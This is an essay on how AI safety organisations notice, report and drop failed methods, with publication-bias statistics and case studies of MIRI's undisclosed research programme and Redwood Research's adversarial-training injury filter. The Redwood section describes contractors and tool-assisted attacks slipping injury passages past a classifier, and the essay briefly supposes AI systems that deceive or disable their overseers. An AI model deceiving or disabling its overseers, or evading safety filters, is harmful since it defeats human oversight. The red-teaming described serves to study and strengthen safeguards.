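# Building AI safety organisations that can conclude their own method does not work

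## Why an organisation may fail to notice, report or act on its own failure

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of ends their developers never intended. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term for the whole effort to prevent and mitigate harm over a system's life, including standards and organisational rules. It uses "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of making a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour acceptably compatible with human values, even when somebody attacks the system or its circumstances change. Some alignment researchers train a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, which they call adversarial training. Others study a model's internal workings, or look for mathematical proofs that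 a system will stay within set bounds.

Many AI safety organisations hired people who knew a particular method, raised money to develop it and built their reputations on it. The people best placed to discover that the method does not work therefore stand to lose the most from discovering it.

These organisations differ in who pays them. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI depend largely on philanthropic grants. Companies that build leading AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams, which have close access to the models and whose findings may affect their employer's products. Governments also fund research. The United Kingdom, for example, does so through the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative science.

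A failed safety method wastes the time and money spent on it, but it can do much more harm if people still trust it, because a developer may release a system it would otherwise have held back and researchers neglect the alternatives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They also warn that risks may still be high when testers search for them and find none, and that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited.

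An organisation may fail to notice its own failure partly because a safety claim concerns something that should not happen. Navaie calls this a hard evidence-of-absence problem, since a model may behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Checks by outsiders would help, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only ten papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%. Nine of the ten did contain a substantive discussion of limitations, so their authors were willing to admit that they might be wrong.

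### Null, negative and inconclusive results

Suppose a team builds a lie detector for language models, a small program that uses a model's internal signals to label each of the model's answers honest or deceptive. Half of the test answers are deceptive, so guessing would get 50% right.

A test gives a **null result** when it detects no effect. The team tries the detector on 50 answers and it labels 27 correctly, or 54%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the detector could be worthless or moderately good.

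A **negative result** comes from a test good enough to count as evidence that the method does not do what its developers hoped. The team now uses 5,000 answers, confirms that the deceptive ones are deceptive, and checks that the training went as planned. The detector gets 50.4% right, with an interval of roughly 49% to 52%. This rules out useful accuracy for answers of this kind.

An **inconclusive result** is a disappointing outcome that poor execution or a bad method could explain equally well. For example, if the detector again scores 50.4% but an engineer discovers that a software bug had shuffled the labels in the training data, the score provides no evidence about whether lie detectors work.

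A team can easily fool itself into calling a negative result inconclusive. Almost every experiment has some flaw, and people look for flaws much harder after a disappointment than after a success.

### Detecting, reporting and giving up

An organisation whose method has failed must detect the failure, report it to people outside the team, and give the method up by moving its staff and money to something else. Detecting the failure means running a test the method could fail and recognising when it has. An organisation can do any one of the three without the others. A team may know privately that its method is useless and publish nothing. It may publish a frank account and keep using the method. Or it may drop the method without telling anyone, and another group may then take two years to find out that it doesn't work.

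Funding affects reporting most directly, because an organisation's next grant may depend on its last result. There are few large funders. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and lists a grant to Redwood Research of more than $70 million over two years. An organisation that lost the support of a funder that size would struggle to replace it. A grantee that suspects its funders might punish bad news therefore has a reason to keep quiet, though none of this shows that these funders do. Funding can also make failure harder to notice if a grant pays for developing a method but not for a serious attempt to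 break it.

Sunk costs mainly make it harder for an organisation to give up on its method. Psychologists and management scholars use the term "escalation of commitment" for the habit of putting more into a failing course because so much has already gone into it. This habit can also make failure harder to recognise. After three years on a method, a team will be tempted to call a negative result inconclusive and ask for a fourth year. An organisation with no other project also has an economic reason to continue.

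Another obstacle is mission identity, the members' sense of what their organisation is. If members define the organisation by a goal, such as reducing the risk from AI, the failure of a method is a setback, but if they define it by the method, failure calls into question why anyone works there. Members who define it by the method may avoid designing a severe test, and if the bad result comes anyway, abandoning the method will feel to them like closing the organisation.

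### What readers see when failures stay hidden

Some arithmetic shows what is lost when only successes come out. Imagine 100 candidate safety methods, of which 10 work. Researchers test each one once. Their tests have 80% power, meaning that a method that works has an 80% chance of passing, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average the results look like this:

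| | Methods that work (10) | Useless methods (90) | All methods (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds an effect | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Null result | 2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |

Readers who see only the successes see 8 true ones and 4.5 false ones. This means 36% of what they read is wrong, even though every researcher was honest and every test was reasonably good. The unpublished null results are far more reliable, since 85.5 of the 87.5 (about 98%) are correct.

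Publishing those nulls would show readers how many methods had been tried, though it would not reduce the number of false successes. Publishing nulls matters even more when the successes are retested. If other teams retest the 12.5 apparent successes in the same way, about 6.4 of the working methods and only 0.2 of the useless ones pass again. Readers who learn of every retest can then tell the working methods from the useless ones fairly well. If the failed retests go unreported, the 4.5 false successes remain unchallenged.

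The table has long been used in debates about the reliability of research. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* traces it to a 2005 paper by John Ioannidis and calls it an instructive simplification. This is fair, because safety methods seldom simply work or fail. Most would help a little, on some models, against some attacks.

The second example concerns a single method that is useless. Ten teams test it independently, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance that all ten correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

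1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the teams that found nothing don't publish, there is a 40% chance that the literature on this useless method will consist entirely of positive results. With twenty teams, the chance is 64%. A single organisation runs a similar risk if it tries its method on ten datasets and reports only the best result, though the risk is somewhat lower if the datasets resemble one another.

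### Who fills the file drawer

Researchers call the stock of finished but unpublished studies the file drawer. It is hard to measure because nobody can look up a study that never appeared. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits got round this in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014) by using the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples for researchers who win a competition. The archive lists every experiment, whether or not it was published. Reviewers had approved each design beforehand and the programme required adequate statistical power, so poor quality could not easily explain why a study went unpublished.

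The three researchers tracked 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, and wrote to the experimenters behind more than 100 of which they could find no trace. They sorted the results into strong (the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses), mixed and null. The experimenters never wrote up 64.6% of the null results, compared with 4.4% of the strong ones. About 62% of the strong results and about 21% of the null results were published.

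Most of the unpublished null results were never written up. Malhotra told Scientific American that social scientists often blame editors and reviewers for missing null results. But among the studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of a result and its publication: 10 of 17 null papers were published, compared with 56 of 87 strong ones. With only 17 null papers, the study could have missed a modest bias, but that could hardly explain the overall gap of 40 percentage points in publication rates between strong and null results.

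Twenty-six of the researchers explained in some detail what had happened to their null results. Fifteen had dropped the project because they thought a null result could not be published, even where they found it interesting. Nine had put it off in favour of other work; one wrote, "There was no paper unfortunately. There still may be in future." The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

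*Knowledge Production Processes*, a follow-up by Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), surveyed people who applied to the same programme between late 2012 and early 2018. The responses covered 544 proposals, 107 of which TESS had funded. Among the funded studies, researchers had not written up 28% of null results, compared with 8% of significant ones. They had written up another 15% of the null results without submitting them, but had submitted every significant result they wrote up. Journals published submitted papers at almost the same rate whatever the result, about 81% for null results and 82% for significant ones.

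The fall from 65% to 28% is encouraging, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the later study had no "mixed" category and relied on what respondents remembered and chose to tell. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, the version that the same three researchers published in 2025, also concludes that the bias comes from authors who do not write up null results, and that it is substantially smaller than it was a decade earlier.

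Journals may still be prejudiced against null results. If researchers submit only their best null papers, equal acceptance rates would hide some prejudice, and Moniz and colleagues concede that the unwritten papers might have fared worse. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) found experimental evidence of such prejudice. Economists judged descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the result was null, and they rated the null versions as less publishable, less important and of lower quality. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. Researchers therefore have some reason to expect a poor reception for null results, but they seem to overestimate how poor it will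 be, and they act on that expectation before any editor sees the paper.

Authors' decisions about what to write up probably matter even more in AI safety, because many groups publish on preprint servers or their own websites, where they don't need an editor's approval. A missing negative result therefore usually means that somebody decided not to write it up. The policy paper *Reproducibility* (2025) observes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. The reasons it gives include rejection by journals, the time that writing up takes from other work, the lack of citations and funders' preference for good news. The last three apply just as much to a blog post.

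The file-drawer problem, in which failed results go unpublished, now also affects AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and run experiments. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out that systems trained on a record biased towards success inherit that bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) adds that in an automated pipeline the output of one stage becomes the input of the next, so an early omission carries through to later stages.

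### Preregistration, registered reports and stopping conditions

Other fields have developed remedies, and each of them addresses a different part of the problem.

**Preregistration** means recording a study's hypotheses, measures and planned analyses in a dated document before anyone sees the data. It is mainly useful for detecting failure. The lie-detector team might write down that it will test 5,000 answers and that success means at least 70% accuracy. It might also require the detector to beat a baseline, a simpler technique that a method must outperform to be worth using, such as asking the model whether it lied. The team can also list the checks that would make the test valid, which makes it much harder to relabel a negative result as "inconclusive" later. Preregistration does not ensure that the test is severe, because a team can preregister an easy one.

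Researchers usually deposit such a document in a study registry, a database of study plans. A public registry also helps somewhat with reporting, because outsiders can see that a study began and ask what became of it. However, Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that most psychology registries subject plans to little scrutiny, and that a registry may develop its own file drawer of studies whose researchers never report results.

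A **registered report** goes further: researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect data. If reviewers are satisfied with the design, the journal accepts the article in principle and commits to publishing it whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results soundly. This mainly improves reporting. It addresses the concern of the fifteen TESS researchers who thought nobody would print a null result, and in psychology, registered reports contain far more null results than ordinary articles. Early review may also help researchers detect failure, because reviewers can point out a weak test while it can still be fixed.

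Neither device obliges anyone to abandon a method. A **stopping condition** is meant to do that. It is a result, date or cost, fixed in advance, at which a project ends or is formally reconsidered. The lie-detector team might agree to disband if its detector has not beaten the baseline within eighteen months or after spending $2 million. The agreement is worth little unless someone other than the project's leader has the authority to enforce it. A stopping condition can also be too strict. In the example of the hundred methods, dropping every method after one null result would throw away two of the ten that work, which is a reason to let some conditions trigger a second, better test before the project closes.

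## MIRI: declaring a research programme a failure without publishing it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave up its largest research programme in December 2020 without having announced a stopping condition for it. Its leaders told the public that the programme had "largely failed". They did not publish the research, so other groups learned very little of the evidence for that conclusion.

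### The research directions of 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. From 2013 its researchers worked mainly on Agent Foundations, the mathematics of how a system can reason and decide well when it is part of the world it reasons about. One result was logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

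In the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, might arrive sooner than they had thought. They announced some new and "very preliminary" lines of research in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). They planned to keep this work private at least until late 2017 and to reassess in the autumn how much effort to give it, but they did not tie that review to any particular result.

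The same document shows that MIRI knew how to hold itself to account. Nate Soares, then its executive director, forecast on a scale from 1 to 5 how much progress MIRI would make in 2017 in each of five areas of its public research, and compared his earlier forecasts with the results. For "error tolerance" he had predicted a 3 in both 2015 and 2016, but the actual score was 1 both times. Another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, took over the forecasting in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). But the 2017 forecasts covered only public research, and outsiders needed forecasts far more for the private programme, because they could see nothing else of it.

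The programme grew quickly. In December 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and warned donors that "most things tried don't work" (MIRI, 2017). Its spending rose from about $1.9 million that year to around $6 million in 2019.

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gave the fullest public account of what the new staff were doing. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical settings in many small steps to reduce its errors. The result may work very well without anyone understanding how. Soares and some colleagues wanted a foundation for building AI systems that was as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. They also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made fully intelligible, and to write software that would test their intuitions about alignment.

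Soares judged progress by what he called deconfusion, which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He conceded that outsiders would have to accept this mostly on abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. That made failure hard to detect even for the researchers themselves, because a researcher who feels less confused every month has no obvious equivalent of a lie detector scoring 50% on a test. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

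### Why MIRI kept the work private

Soares announced in the same post that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected release to improve safety.

Soares worried mainly that a good theory of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tells a programmer how large the rounding error in a calculation could be but does not make computers faster, so publishing it carries no such risk. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought researchers could not tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

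Soares also had practical reasons for not publishing. MIRI researchers reported that they shied away from ideas they might later have to worry about publishing, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. Writing papers also took time, and he doubted that half-formed ideas would help anyone else.

These are reasonable arguments for keeping early work private, but Soares acknowledged that he expected "substantial" drawbacks, including less scientific feedback, more difficulty in recruiting and raising money, and lost opportunities to speed up other people's research. Readers discussed the policy in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). One, preparing a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Another pointed out that future recruits learn the field by reading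 what MIRI publishes. A third defended the policy by comparing it to biosecurity, where discussing a defence in public can give an attacker ideas.

*Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that several donors also said they disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or could not evaluate the organisation without more published research. The December 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. The review lists other possible reasons, including cryptocurrency prices, changes to US tax law and the absence of any very large gift, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from secrecy.

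### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI expressed mild disappointment in its public reports on the programme for two years before the reports turned negative. In its review of 2018, it called progress "steady and significant", though significantly slower than it would have liked. MIRI (2019) reported that Soares again had "a sense of steady progress" in December 2019. He felt less confused each week, and gave the example of discovering that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he admitted he had expected more exciting results by then. He still thought they would come reasonably soon, and MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

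A year later he had changed his mind. MIRI (2020) quoted his verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The criterion was therefore the confidence of two people. They were well placed to judge, since they had developed the ideas with a colleague, Benya Fallenstein, and people seldom call their own ideas a failure without good reason. But MIRI disclosed no experiment with a negative result, and no independent reviewer had seen the work.

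Soares also said that he did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have executed it badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. The result is therefore inconclusive under the definitions used here. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

They stopped anyway because they believed they were working to a deadline. Suppose a team thinks AGI will arrive in ten years, but its method needs twenty at the present pace. The team should look for something else even if the theory is sound. This reasoning lets an organisation give up a method without proving that it doesn't work. It also weakens the pull of sunk costs, because each further year spent on the method leaves less time for alternatives. But it could lead a team to drop a good idea too early. Soares seems to have held the belief sincerely. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer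 Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account because he expects AI to kill everyone, so he held the belief before the programme began.

In response to the decision, some staff left MIRI because the new direction did not suit their skills, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others moved to different experiments. Annual spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI still supported the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

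MIRI's finances were fairly secure when it made the announcement. The December 2020 update lists $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. The total, roughly $6.4 million, was at least $1 million less than MIRI spent. But MIRI had started the year with enough reserves to cover 1.2 to 1.4 years of spending, which should have left it with about a year's worth, and it felt able to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

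Soares made his hopeful report during an appeal for $1 million, and admitted failure in a year when MIRI was not running one. This could be a coincidence, since MIRI had another year of research to be disappointed by, and the 2019 appeal did tell donors that progress was slower than expected. But it is also what one would expect if organisations find it easier to be frank when no grant or donation depends on what they say. A funder could encourage frankness by paying for enough reserves for an organisation to survive it.

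### What other researchers could not learn

The case for secrecy weakened once the programme had failed. A failed idea is less likely to speed up dangerous AI than a successful one, though a failed attempt at safe design may still contain something useful to people building more powerful systems. The work had also become more valuable to others as a warning. In the 2018 discussion, one reader had wondered what an alternative to gradient descent might look like, and sketched a model made of small, reusable units, each simple enough for a person to understand. Two years later, that reader could not find out whether MIRI had tried anything similar and, if so, where it had failed.

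MIRI could have said more without publishing the ideas themselves. When it posted a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2025), a reader asked for a list of projects and their costs. For work too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours spent, the general class of project and whether it was still active. The reader also asked which failures MIRI considered justifiable given what it knew at the time.

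An employee, speaking personally, replied that a research push of "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This probably refers to the 2017 programme, though the dates do not quite match. The employee said that MIRI published no exhaustive list mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and less because of secrecy. MIRI looked for donors who would accept that, the employee said. The employee also thought that MIRI's private estimates of a project's chances had proved "pretty calibrated". That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the estimates. MIRI could let them check with little effort by sealing dated forecasts and releasing them after each project ends.

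### An identity that did not depend on the method

MIRI could drop its main programme and carry on partly because its members defined it by the goal of preventing a catastrophe. Building a transparent alternative to gradient descent was only one way to pursue that goal. MIRI also had practice at changing course. Its founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It later spent several years building communities of people interested in reasoning and existential risk before it took up Agent Foundations. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, drew a general rule from this history. He cited the motto "keep your identity small" and wrote that if an old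 belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, MIRI should "just ditch" it and move on.

An organisation with a small identity may still struggle to change methods, because it hired its staff for particular skills. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, added a dissenting note to the update, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI's advantage still lay in research. A reader asked whether people recruited for technical skill could become good at policy and public communication. A very broad goal also has a drawback, because the failure of a method can never show that the organisation ought to close. MIRI describes its aim throughout as making the long-term future go well, and both hastening AI and trying to halt it could serve that aim.

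The update said MIRI would now prioritise policy and communications. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action look more likely. MIRI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 one team worked on public communication, another on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and little technical alignment research remained. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and again called for a global halt.

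Reserves made this second change easier as well. MIRI had enough to cover just over two years at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024). The first real test of whether donors would follow came a year later, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and said it did not know how many past funders would support the new work. It aimed for $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the match, which left it well short of the target whether or not the $1.8 million includes the match.

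### Did the failure change MIRI's mind about anything else?

After its own programme failed, MIRI said in its 2020 update that its leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals, and that their next project was unlikely to resemble anything popular elsewhere. MIRI now says that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", and expects human extinction by default if companies build superintelligence.

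One could read the failure as support for this pessimism, since a talented team tried hard and got nowhere. But only one of Soares's three explanations, the difficulty of the problem, bears on other people's chances, and he could not tell it apart from bad execution or a flawed theory. A long shot that misses is weak evidence in any case. Suppose a programme like MIRI's had a 10% chance of success if alignment is fairly hard and a 2% chance if it is extremely hard. Somebody who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after the failure, put the probability of "extremely hard" at

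0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

The failure might also have prompted doubts about MIRI's own judgement. In 2019 its leaders thought they were on a productive track, and a year later they had given up on it. If they misjudged the promise of the research they knew best, they may also underrate research they know less well. MIRI can fairly answer that it had warned from the start that most attempts would fail, and that its objections to other methods rest on separate arguments, which may be right. But the members had built their organisation around a view of the problem as well as a goal. Bourgon's small identity includes "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges ahead. Giving up the 2017 programme did not require anyone to question those intuitions. A failed solution fits the belief that the problem is close to insoluble, and it would have been much harder for MIRI to report that somebody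 else's method was working.

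## Redwood Research: a missed target that did not test the method

Redwood Research, which started in 2021, tried to use adversarial training to build a system that would never do one particular thing. It missed that target by a wide margin. Redwood told the public far more about its failed project than MIRI did about its own, publishing its test results with error bars and later a correction of its first account. Readers still could not tell whether the method worked, because the team had made enough mistakes that a sound method might have missed the target too.

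### The target

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Redwood's board, proposed trying adversarial training on a simple task. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that made it fail. The task was for a language model to read three sentences of a story and add a fourth that didn't describe anybody getting hurt. The injury stands in for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, such as an AI system disabling the people who oversee it. A system might fail at random, too rarely for any test to catch but often enough to matter over hundreds of millions of uses. It might also fail only in unusual circumstances, perhaps ones that an attacker has arranged.

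Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, described the plan about seven weeks into the work in *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021). He wanted a filter so good that nobody could find a story opening with a noticeable chance of getting an injury past it. The filtered stories also had to be nearly as good as the unfiltered ones. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Shlegeris was unsure how many to aim for, but suggested enough that Redwood would have to do "something novel and interesting" to get there. Christiano spoke of ten or more. The team planned to offer the public a bounty for finding a failure once it knew of none itself.

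### The filter and its attackers

The filter was a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a sentence describes a new injury. The system drew sentences from a story generator until one scored low enough. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set the limit at about 0.2%, which also rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. This barely lowered the quality of the writing, since readers still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time.

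The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results. Contractors first wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss. GPT-3, a larger language model, then reworded these to make another 12,514. In the last round, contractors rewrote violent passages using software that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested substitutes, ranked by how much each would lower it. This produced 4,904 more passages, including one in which a swordsman looks down to see his trouser leg darkening from the inside.

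The team then tested the classifier on 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, and timed contractors as they tried to make it fail. The attack times below come from the final version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, and the estimated failure rates come from an earlier version.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
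| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without any filter, about 2.4% of the sentences described an injury. An ordinary classifier with a strict threshold cut that rate about 800-fold before adversarial training began. Adversarial training did not measurably change the rate of random failures, but it roughly doubled the time an attacker needed to find a failure.

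### Correcting the first account

Redwood's first blog post about these results presented them as progress. The team pointed out that finding a failure by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 passages, costing about $10,000, while a contractor using the software could find one in 13 minutes for about $8. It described this as about 1,000 times cheaper. But as a reader objected, this compared a deliberate search with no search at all.

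The early version of the paper had a fairer comparison, but it relied on one contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the software and one in three and a half hours without it. When Redwood ran a larger experiment, the advantage shrank from tenfold to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. Redwood rounded this up to "twice as fast" and guessed that the advantage would be greater for more glaring failures.

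Another reader had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude, saw a doubling, and asked whether the project had worked at all. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in an August 2022 interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

In a follow-up post the next month, Redwood called the tone of its first account "too positive" and said it regretted giving a misleading impression. It added a notice saying so to the top of the original. It also reported two new, unflattering results.

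The first result concerned tool-assisted attacks that the team had held back from training. About two thirds of them contained an injury, yet the classifier gave more than 99% of them an injury probability below 0.5. The working filter used a far stricter limit, so it did not let 99% of attacks through, but the result suggests that the classifier had learned very little from thousands of similar examples. The second result was a glaring failure that a staff member found in about 40 minutes with the software. In that text, a man's eyes explode and he dies, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to let it through.

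### Why the failure was not a negative result

Redwood also said it had not "successfully demonstrated a negative result", because poor choices in training could explain what happened. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so the contractors wrote ambiguous injuries and the classifier rarely saw blatant ones. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to spot signs of the rewriting software without becoming better at recognising injuries.

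This explanation could be an excuse, but it is more credible because Redwood listed the flaws while withdrawing its own favourable claims. Redwood also drew the modest negative conclusion that nobody should expect to achieve this kind of reliability easily while making many mistakes.

Some invented numbers show how much execution matters. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound. A well-run project would reach its target 80% of the time if the method is sound, and never if it isn't. If the project fails, the chance that the method is sound drops to

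0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17%.

Now suppose the project is so badly run that it would succeed only 10% of the time even with a sound method. After a failure, the chance that the method is sound is still

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%.

The same disappointing outcome is strong evidence in one case and almost no evidence in the other. Redwood could have made its failure more informative in four ways.

Redwood could have set a threshold for success beforehand. Because Shlegeris had not specified how many nines of reliability the team was aiming for, the team could present a doubling of attack time as an achievement. If it had written down that attacks must take at least ten times as long, everyone would have agreed that it had missed its target.

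Redwood could have checked that it could make a known method work, for example by first reproducing an adversarial-training result that other researchers had already established. Laboratory scientists call this kind of check a positive control. They include a sample that should give a positive result, and if it doesn't, they suspect the equipment. Redwood could also have checked during the project that the classifier was learning from the attacks. It published that check only after the paper, and the classifier failed it.

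Redwood could have chosen a task on which failure reflected the method rather than a weak model. The classifier had 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was small even then, and it often missed injuries because it could not follow the story. A bigger model would have made fewer such mistakes but taught little about alignment, where the worry is that a capable system will do harm competently. The definition of injury made this worse because it included deaths that a passage only hinted at. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had judged success by a narrow definition and trained on a broader one, to leave a margin of safety. Redwood later suggested counting only vivid descriptions of injury and training the story generator itself. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and any failures would come from models capable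 enough to recognise the injury they were describing.

One reader found that GPT-3 could spot the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when told to work through it sentence by sentence. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the important question was how easily somebody could find a new attack on GPT-3.

Finally, Redwood needed much more data.

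### The rule of three

Suppose a filter fails on a fraction *p* of its outputs. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent random outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* samples contain no failures. A team that wants to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 samples without a failure, which would cost around $100,000 at the price Redwood gave for labelling. Showing ten nines of reliability, a failure rate below 1 in 10 billion, would take 30 billion such samples and about $10 billion.

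Redwood's test was much smaller. About 74,000 of its passages passed the final classifier, so even finding no failures would only have shown a failure rate below roughly 1 in 25,000. The test found two failures, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 6.3 and the bound to about 1 in 12,000. Ziegler and colleagues got a slightly better bound, about 1 in 18,000, with a more elaborate method, but warned that their error bars were probably too narrow.

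The test was also too small to show whether adversarial training reduced random failures, so Redwood's finding on this point is a null result. Detecting a drop from 3 to 1.5 failures per 100,000 with 80% power would have required roughly 1.5 million accepted passages for each classifier.

A team can find errors with less labelling by checking only the passages that barely pass the filter, as Shlegeris recommended. But this will miss cases where the classifier is confidently wrong, such as the man with the exploding eyes. The team also can't apply the rule of three to these passages, because they aren't a random sample. The classifier missed two injuries in 2,447, yet a contractor with the right software could still fool it in under half an hour.

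### Outside criticism and a single large funder

In spring 2023 anonymous critics published an assessment of Redwood. They counted just over $21 million in grants, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the total paid for an office that Redwood ran for several organisations. The critics thought the research underwhelming for the money. They called this project's failure "wholly unsurprising" because machine-learning researchers had failed for almost a decade to make models robust to attack. They argued that more reading and advice from specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

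Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that one could say the same of any ambitious project after it failed. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem, and the critics agreed that the choice was reasonable. But he also thought Redwood should have realised much sooner that its approaches were not working. After the paper, Redwood spent several months on simpler versions of the task before stopping, and he thought one or two months should have been enough to decide. Setting a review date in advance might have led to an earlier decision.

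The critics also worried about Redwood's closeness to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many of its staff worked in Redwood's office. The critics argued that this made an unbiased assessment harder and gave Redwood little reason to write up its work for outsiders, since the funder could see it anyway. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that output was too low and blamed much of this on management, but disputed other parts of the assessment. One commenter was surprised that he did not address conflicts of interest. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the money would otherwise have gone to other groups, because grantmakers had too little time to assess them. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also taken up some of that time.

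Redwood does not seem to have lost this funder's support through its public admission, since the grant of more than $70 million that Manifund lists came later. That is mildly encouraging for other grantees. But this funder had a seat on Redwood's board and had probably heard the bad news already. An organisation without such ties might have more to fear from publishing bad news.

### Leaving adversarial training

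The injury project's numbers are out of date and do not apply to the systems of 2026. Developers now routinely train models far larger than the project's, and the filters around them, on attacks that people and other models have devised. This adversarial training is a standard safeguard, though determined attackers still find ways through.

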